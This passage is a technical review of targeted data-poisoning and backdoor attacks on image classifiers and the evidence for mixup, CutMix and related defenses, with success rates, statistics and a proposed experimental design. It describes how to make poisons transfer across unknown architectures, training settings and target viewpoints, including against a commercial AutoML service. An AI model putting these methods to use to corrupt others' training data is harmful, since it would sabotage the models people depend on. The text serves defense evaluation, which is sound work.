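### MetaPoison under unfamiliar training settings

The benchmark doesn't show that targeted poisoning is harmless. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote in an early abstract that existing methods "fail in realistic settings", but in the published abstract they say only that it remains unclear how dangerous these methods are. They add in the later version's conclusion that some recent methods should worry practitioners.

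*MetaPoison*, which the benchmark leaves out, provides some of the best evidence that an attack can still work when training changes. The attacker simulates two steps of the victim's training on each of 24 networks and adjusts the poisons to lower the adversarial loss after those steps. The networks are at different stages of training, and the attacker regularly restarts them from new random weights so that the poisons don't depend on one particular network.

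This attack reached 100 percent success in the fine-tuning setup that had favored feature collision, using about 25 poisons among 50,000 images and without blending the target into them. It succeeded 72 percent of the time against a 20-layer ResNet trained from scratch, using 500 poisoned dog images to target bird images.

*MetaPoison* also tests victims whose training settings differ from the attacker's. The attacker made the poisons on a six-layer network with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 125 images, and no augmentation or other regularization. The victims used a different learning rate, batch size or regularization, or added crops and flips. For each of 10 target birds, 30 victim networks trained on the poisons. Augmentation and large changes to the learning rate or batch size lowered poison success only modestly.

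*MetaPoison* calls its poisons' resistance to augmentation surprising, and the evidence from gradient matching is mixed. Geiping and colleagues found that crops and flips cut the success of poisons not designed to withstand them by about two thirds, but Chen and colleagues saw almost no effect. Using many networks to make the poisons may also help them tolerate augmentation, although *MetaPoison* doesn't test this directly.

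When the victim used a different architecture from the attacker, success depended on which network the poisons were made on. Poisons made on the 20-layer ResNet succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against other architectures. Poisons made on VGG13 did much worse against the ResNet, possibly because VGG13 lacks batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can still choose one that produces poisons that work well on others.

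The attack even had some success against Google Cloud AutoML. More than 15 percent of the 20 trained models, two for each of 10 birds, gave the target the adversarial label at a budget of 0.5 percent. This rate is far below those on known networks, but the attacker knew almost nothing about the victim model.

The poisons don't all have to reach the victim either. In a test on one bird, 500 poisons drawn at random from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 made as a complete set. *MetaPoison* suggests the larger set may be easier to optimize.

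These results also have limits. Most of the tests use dogs as poisons and birds as targets. The victim models usually trained without augmentation, and the 20-layer ResNet reached only about 80 percent accuracy. In the from-scratch tests, the attacker could shift an image's colors slightly as well as change each pixel value by up to 8, so the poisons could exceed the benchmark's bound.

### When the target looks different

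Most of these attacks assume the attacker has the exact image the victim will later classify. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this assumption by flipping the target image horizontally after training. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92 to 7 percent, and Convex Polytope's fell from 88 to 40 percent. They argue that a real object will usually differ from the attacker's photo by more than a flip, so physical attacks should do even worse.

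The flip may be a harsher test than it appears, because the baseline networks were trained without flips. A network trained with flips learns to treat an image and its mirror image alike, so an attack on one should carry over to the other more often. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't repeat the test with such a network.

The attacker can also prepare for changes in the target image. *MetaPoison* describes an attack on more than 10 augmented copies of one target at once. The attack averages the adversarial loss over the copies. Its success rates were above 10 percent but lower than against a single fixed image.

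In a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues ran the Witches' Brew attack using one photo of a real car, then tested the trained network on photos taken from all around the car. The attack worked only when the test photos came from about the same angle as the attacker's photo, which supports Schwarzschild and colleagues' concern.

With ten photos from different angles, the attack did much better. It succeeded on 64 percent of the unseen photos on average across four networks. Chen and colleagues' own version, which also matches the gradient's length, succeeded on 83 percent. It minimizes

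$$\|g_{\text{adv}} - g_{\text{poi}}\|^2 \left(1 - \frac{g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_{\text{poi}}}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poi}}\|}\right)$$

Here $g_{\text{adv}}$ is the average gradient from the attacker's photos with the adversarial label, and $g_{\text{poi}}$ is the average gradient from the poisons. The first factor is small only when the two gradients are similar in both length and direction.

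Length matters because the poisons' normally short gradients have little effect on the weights. Suppose two sets of poisons have gradients in the same direction, at a cosine $c > 0$ to $g_{\text{adv}}$, but one gradient is longer. For a small training step, Chen and colleagues show that the longer gradient lowers the adversarial loss more on any photo whose own gradient $g(x)$ satisfies

$$\|g(x) - g_{\text{adv}}\| < c\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|$$

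When the poisons match the target's direction more closely, a new photo's gradient can differ more from the average and still benefit from the extra length.

Digital changes were a poor substitute for more photos. When Chen and colleagues cropped and flipped the attacker's photos while making the poisons, the attack succeeded less often on unseen photos. They suggest that some of the poisons' effect went toward changes that don't occur when a camera moves around a car. For the same reason, Schwarzschild and colleagues' flip test may be a weak measure of how well an attack would work from a new viewpoint.

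Chen and colleagues also photographed a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard in two scenes. The attacker had 20 photos of each object and could perturb 0.5 percent of the images in a 100-class subset of ImageNet by up to 8/255. The attack succeeded on 55 percent of the remaining photos, so it still worked despite some change in background and lighting, but less reliably than it had on new views of cars on CIFAR-10.

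The attacker's choice of network still mattered. Poisons made on VGG11 succeeded 80 percent of the time against ResNet-18, but poisons made on ResNet-18 succeeded only 17 percent of the time against VGG11. Training length seemed less important. In one run on the full ImageNet dataset, the victim trained for 120 epochs, twice as long as the attacker's network, and the attack succeeded on 99 percent of the unseen photos.

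The new objective also helped when the target didn't change. On Schwarzschild and colleagues' from-scratch benchmark, the attack's average success rate was 38 percent when the attacker prepared the poison on one network and 46 percent with four. The four networks were all ResNet-18s, and the attack still succeeded much less often against VGG11 (19 percent) than against ResNet-18 (61 percent).

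## How much of the measured protection depends on the test

A defense can only stop attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so an attack's success rate without a defense limits how much protection a test can measure. A perfect defense lowers the success rate by 80 percentage points if the attack would otherwise succeed 80 percent of the time, but by only 22 points if it would succeed 22 percent of the time. Both figures are undefended success rates for feature collision, and both come from the same software.

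### Where the 80 and 95 percent came from

In 2021, Borgnia and colleagues found that, without a defense, feature collision succeeded 80 percent of the time and Convex Polytope 95 percent. They wrote that they followed the settings and constraints of the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. They used the same software to test two backdoor attacks. The hidden-trigger backdoor gives each poison the features of an image with a trigger patch. The clean-label backdoor distorts training images to make them harder to classify, then adds the patch.

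The table compares their undefended rates with two sets of results from Schwarzschild and colleagues, one from the benchmark's white-box transfer test and one from re-creations of each attack's original experiment.

| Attack | Undefended rate in the 2021 mixing tests (%) | Benchmark (%) | Re-created original experiment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 80 | 22 | 92 |
| Convex Polytope | 95 | 33 | 88 |
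| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 60 | 10 | 69 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 65 | 5 | 86 |

All four success rates in the mixing tests are far above the benchmark's and much closer to those of the re-created originals. Chance can't explain the gap from the benchmark. If feature collision's true success rate were 22 percent, 16 or more successes in 20 trials would occur less than once in 10 million tests.

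Easy targets can't explain it either. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran feature collision on targets they had selected as especially vulnerable, in a setup like the benchmark's transfer test, and it succeeded only 28 percent of the time. A larger poison budget would explain the result for feature collision but not for Convex Polytope, which reached only 49 percent success in the benchmark even with ten times as many poisons.

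The most likely explanation is that Borgnia and colleagues ran the re-created original experiments instead of the standardized benchmark, although this doesn't fit everything they wrote. The original feature-collision experiment had no hard limit on pixel changes, and when Schwarzschild and colleagues added the benchmark's limit of 8/255, the attack's success rate fell to 7 percent. Feature collision is therefore very unlikely to have reached 80 percent in the original experiment under the benchmark's constraints. Borgnia and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy.

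Mixup and CutMix both reduced feature collision's success to 5 percent, and Schwarzschild and colleagues got 4 percent by switching the victim from an AlexNet variant to ResNet-18. If the mixup and CutMix tests did use the original experiments, mixing worked about as well as changing the network would have. It still protected the AlexNet variant, but a more modern network would have had much less to gain from it.

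The same issue affects the backdoor results. Mixup reduced the hidden-trigger attack's success rate from 60 to 20 percent, and CutMix reduced it to 10 percent, the same rate that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured in the benchmark with no defense. Mixup reduced the clean-label attack's success rate from 65 to 25 percent, and CutMix reduced it to 15 percent. In the benchmark, that attack succeeded 5 percent of the time with no defense.

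Protection is also harder to detect when the attack has a low success rate without a defense. At 22 percent, feature collision would succeed in about 4 of 20 undefended trials. If it succeeded in 1 of 20 trials with mixup, a gap that large would appear about a third of the time even if mixup did nothing.

### Gradient matching at 90 and at 26 percent

Gradient matching's success rate against undefended models also depends on the test. It was 90 percent in the 2020 test of mixing by Borgnia and colleagues, which used a perturbation bound of 16/255 and 40 epochs of training, but 26 percent in the from-scratch benchmark, which used a bound of 8/255 and 200 epochs.

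Part of this gap comes from the choice of networks. The 26 percent is an average over three architectures, while Borgnia and colleagues used only ResNet-18, on which the benchmark rate was 45 percent. The remaining 45 points of the gap must come from the bound, the training length or smaller differences between the recipes. The tighter bound probably matters most, because Geiping and colleagues found that the attack did worse at 8/255 than at 16/255. The effect of training five times as long is unknown.

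Even at 16/255 and a 1 percent budget, Han and colleagues measured an undefended rate of 95 percent, Chen and colleagues 82 percent, and Hong and colleagues 65 percent. This 30-point range is as large as the drop Borgnia and colleagues measured for cutout, from 90 to 60 percent, so it's unsafe to compare an undefended rate from one study with a defended rate from another.

Borgnia and colleagues tested mixing against gradient matching only at 16/255, and Peery only at 32/255, so the effect of mixing at the benchmark's bound of 8/255 is unknown. Mixing might do better there, because it would weaken perturbations that are already faint. But the attacks that still work at 8/255 may be the ones against the easiest targets, which could also be the hardest to protect. Twenty trials would be too few to find out. Even if mixing had no effect, a gap as large as 9 successes in 20 without it and 4 in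 20 with it would appear by chance about 18 percent of the time.

### What 20 runs can show

An exact 95 percent interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For $s$ successes in $n$ independent trials, the upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $s$ or fewer successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which $s$ or more would occur that rarely:

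$$\sum_{i=0}^{s}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=s}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025$$

Poisoning succeeded against four-image mixup in one of 20 trials. If the true success rate were 24.9 percent, 20 trials would produce no successes 0.3 percent of the time and one success 2.2 percent of the time. The chance of at most one success would then be 2.5 percent, so the upper limit on the true rate is about 25 percent.

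The next table gives the intervals for the gradient-matching tests on CIFAR-10. It also gives the chance that a defense with no effect would differ from the undefended result by at least as much as observed, in either direction. For the three rates that 20 trials can't produce, the calculations use an assumed number of trials, the smallest that can produce the rate: 19 for MaxUp against the basic attack, and 11 for two-image mixup and 16 for cutout against the adaptive attack.

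| Training method | Basic attack, 95% interval | Chance of such a gap | Adaptive attack, 95% interval | Chance of such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 68–99% | – | 68–99% | – |
| mixup, two images | 23–68% | 0.6% | 39–94% | 32% |
| mixup, four images | 0–25% | under 0.001% | 32–77% | 3% |
| CutMix | 51–91% | 41% | 36–81% | 6% |
| Cutout | 36–81% | 6% | 54–96% | 64% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 0–26% | under 0.001% | 6–44% | 0.002% |

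The table contains ten comparisons with the undefended network, so at least one is fairly likely to look impressive by luck. A common correction divides the usual 5 percent significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.5 percent. Only three results pass: four-image mixup against the basic attack, and MaxUp against both attacks. These two defenses are also the ones that lowered clean accuracy by several points.

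Two-image mixup narrowly misses the threshold against the basic attack. It probably has some effect, because it also reduced the attack's success on ImageNet from 9 in 10 to 5 in 10, although that drop alone could easily be chance. Four-image mixup reduced the attack's success to 3 in 10, and a drop that large would appear by chance about 2 percent of the time. There is no convincing evidence that CutMix or cutout protects against gradient matching, or that two-image mixup protects against an attacker who expects it.

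Adapting the attack to the defense clearly increased its success only against four-image mixup, from 1 to 11 successes in 20. If adapting made no difference, a rise like that would appear by chance about once in 1,000 tests. The rise against two-image mixup, from 45 to 72 percent, would appear about a quarter of the time. Against CutMix, successes fell from 15 to 12, but chance alone could explain this because such a drop would appear about half the time.

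Three of the four feature-space results also pass the 0.5 percent threshold. CutMix passes against both feature collision and Convex Polytope, while mixup passes only against feature collision. Against Convex Polytope, mixup's interval of 46 to 88 percent overlaps the undefended interval of 75 to 100 percent.

### Impossible percentages and repeated results

It is also unclear from the percentages what counted as a trial. Borgnia and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 86.25 percent of the time against noisy training (DP-SGD), averaged over 20 trials. That figure requires at least 80 yes-or-no results, with 69 successes in 80. Geiping and colleagues' usual design, which trains 8 networks for each of 10 cases, also gives 80 results, so some figures in the mixing papers may come from it. Cutout's 81.25 percent would also fit that design, as 65 successes in 80.

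Eighty results of this kind contain less information than 80 independent trials. If all eight networks trained on the same poisons always gave the same result, the experiment would effectively have only 10 trials. In general, with $n$ cases and $m$ networks per case, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar the results within a case are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Data from Xu and colleagues on airplane targets imply a value between roughly 0.3 and 0.8. Eighty networks would then be worth only about 12 to 25 independent trials, so a percentage that seems to come from a larger experiment may be no more reliable than one from 20 runs.

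The 2021 paper also repeats the 2020 gradient-matching results on CIFAR-10 rather than independently replicating them. Borgnia and colleagues call it an extended version of the earlier paper, and its success rates for mixup, CutMix, cutout and MaxUp are the same, just reported with more digits. The agreement between the two papers is therefore no reason to be more confident in the results. The ImageNet and feature-space tests are new.

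The results for patch-trigger backdoors did change between Borgnia and colleagues' 2020 paper, which averaged over 4 runs, and their 2021 paper, which averaged over 20. With patches on every image of one class, the attack's success rate under CutMix was 36 percent in the first paper and 14.1 percent in the second. With patches on a tenth of the class, the rate under CutMix fell from 23 to 7.0 percent, and the undefended rate fell from 57 to 45.6 percent. CutMix beat mixup in both papers.

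### Easy and hard targets

The choice of targets can also change a measured rate. *MetaPoison* tested poisoned frogs against 20 different airplanes and found that success was "highly variable". It depended more on the particular target image than on the pair of classes. (The text says that each airplane's rate comes from 20 victim networks, but the figure's caption says 12.)

Xu and colleagues measured this variation on a larger scale for gradient matching. They tried to have each of the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set classified as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attacks, and ran each attack against eight newly initialized networks. The average success rate was 78.94 percent, but few attacks were close to it. Of the attacks, 58.67 percent succeeded on all eight networks, and 17.44 percent succeeded on fewer than 40 percent of them.

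The same average can therefore result from very different kinds of protection. When two-image mixup reduces poison success to 45 percent, each target might have roughly even odds of being misclassified, or the attack might still work every time on nearly half of the targets and never on the rest. The difference matters to someone worried about one particular image, but Borgnia and colleagues report only averages.

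The adversarial label also matters. Xu and colleagues repeated the attacks on 100 images from every class, half of them chosen as hard to poison and half as easy. For birds, the average success rate was 60 percent with the least successful adversarial label and 84 percent with the most successful. For cats, the rates were 92 and 99 percent. Two small tests could give different success rates just because one included more cats.

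When every run uses a new random target, the 95 percent interval already includes this variation. But comparisons between defenses are noisier than they need to be if each defense faces different targets.

### How steadily a clean network labels the target

Xu and colleagues tried to predict which targets are easy to poison without running any attack. They train $R$ networks on clean data from different random starting weights, for $E$ epochs each. After every epoch, they check whether the network classifies the target correctly. Their measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of these checks that come out right:

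$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{RE}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{e=1}^{E} a_{r,e}$$

Here $a_{r,e}$ is 1 if network $r$ gives the target its correct label after epoch $e$, and 0 otherwise. With 100 networks and 40 epochs, each CIFAR-10 target gets 4,000 checks. The idea is that an image whose predicted label keeps changing during clean training lies near a class boundary, so a few poisons can push it across.

Three photos of cars fit the idea that gradient matching succeeds more often against images that clean networks classify less reliably. Clean networks classified the first photo correctly in 99.88 percent of the checks, and the attack succeeded against it 22 percent of the time. They classified the second correctly in 67.75 percent of the checks, and the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time. They classified the third correctly in 2.75 percent, and the attack succeeded 99 percent of the time.

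In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 highest-EPA images in each class with the 50 lowest. For airplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28 percent of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83 percent on the low-EPA images. This gap comes entirely from the choice of targets, and it is larger than the effect of two-image mixup in the 2020 test.

Some of the low-EPA successes are trivial, because clean networks often misclassify those images. In a later analysis, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of the 9,000 target-label pairs because a clean model already gave the target the adversarial label. They don't mention removing these pairs from the EPA comparison. But trivial successes probably don't explain the gap. Even if a quarter of the attacks on low-EPA airplanes had succeeded trivially, the rest would have to succeed about 92 percent of the time to produce the reported average.

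EPA is much less useful for randomly chosen targets. Among 200 random airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144. Squared, this means EPA accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in success. For Bullseye Polytope the correlation was −0.511, so EPA accounts for about 26 percent.

A test on another network suggests why EPA can separate targets at the extremes but not rank those in between. Against VGG-13, with one of the two adversarial labels tested, gradient matching succeeded 9 percent of the time on high-EPA targets, 97 percent on medium-EPA targets and 100 percent on low-EPA targets. If most targets are nearly always vulnerable, EPA can identify a small resistant group, but the others differ too little in vulnerability to be ranked.

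The measure also failed on TinyImageNet. With one adversarial label, gradient matching succeeded on 66 percent of high-EPA targets, 84 percent of medium ones and only 25 percent of low ones, nearly the reverse of the expected order. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 images. They also trained only 8 clean networks, compared with 100 on CIFAR-10, so the EPA values were less precise.

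Even on CIFAR-10, the trained network's final confidence, a quicker measure than EPA, didn't show which images were easier to attack. Xu and colleagues compared high-EPA airplanes with a group whose EPA was somewhat lower, about 92 percent. The network was more than 99.8 percent confident in the correct label for both groups, but the attack succeeded 47 percent of the time on the first and 91 percent on the second.

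Xu and colleagues recommend testing attacks on the hardest targets, to avoid overstating what the attacks can do. A test of a defense should instead include many easy targets, because those images most need protection. Xu and colleagues did not test mixup or CutMix, so it remains unknown whether mixing protects easy targets or only those already hard to poison.

### A test that would isolate mixing

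A better test would attack the same targets, with the same adversarial labels, on networks trained with and without mixing. If $\hat p_i^{\,\text{plain}}$ and $\hat p_i^{\,\text{mix}}$ are the success rates for target $i$ under the two kinds of training, the measured protection over $n$ targets is

$$\hat d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat p_i^{\,\text{plain}}-\hat p_i^{\,\text{mix}}\big)$$

An easy target then raises both rates instead of favoring one side. With $m$ victim networks per target for each kind of training, the uncertainty is

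$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat d)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2+\frac{w_{\text{plain}}+w_{\text{mix}}}{m}\right)$$

where $\tau^2$ is how much the true protection varies between targets, and each $w$ is the variation between networks trained on the same poisons. Adding networks shrinks only the second term, while adding targets shrinks both, so targets should come first. With 100 targets, and protection between 0 and 100 points for each, the 95 percent interval would extend at most about 10 points either way.

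The test still needs several random seeds per target. *MetaPoison* trained 300 victims on each of six sets of poisons aimed at the same bird. About half the victims misclassified the bird as intended, although those trained on the same set differed only in the randomness of training. The six sets were about equally effective, so training many victims per target seems more important than making many sets of poisons. Four victims per target would be enough to show whether mixing makes the attack less likely to succeed on every target or protects some targets completely and others not at all.

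Each training recipe should be tested against two sets of poisons, one prepared for crops and flips and one prepared for mixing, because poisons prepared for the wrong recipe may fail for that reason alone. For the second set, the attacker should mix the poisons with other images while optimizing them, instead of only starting from a network trained with mixing. With 100 targets, two sets of poisons, two training recipes and four seeds, the experiment requires 1,600 victim networks. That is far more than 20 runs per defense, but Xu and colleagues ran 72,000 attack trials for their EPA comparison on CIFAR-10.

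Matching accuracy and training length takes two separate controls. After 40 epochs each, four-image mixup was about 4.6 points less accurate than ordinary training. One control should therefore be an ordinary network stopped early, at the same accuracy as the mixup network. If it resists the poisons equally well, poorer fitting could account for the protection. The other control should train both networks for longer, until mixup no longer lowers accuracy or accuracy stops improving. The learning-rate schedule, the number of weight updates and the use of crops and flips should otherwise be identical.

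Training networks on clean data would show how often each target gets the attacker's chosen label without an attack. Researchers should also record every other wrong label, because if a defense changes an airplane's predicted label from "frog" to "ship", the attack has failed but the airplane is still misclassified.

Because researchers know which images are poisons, they can, unlike a real victim, mix only the clean images with one another and leave the poisons unmixed, or mix only the poisons with clean images and leave everything else unmixed. If the first version protects the target, the benefit comes from how mixing changes the network. The benefit comes from mixing's effect on the poisons if only the second version protects the target.
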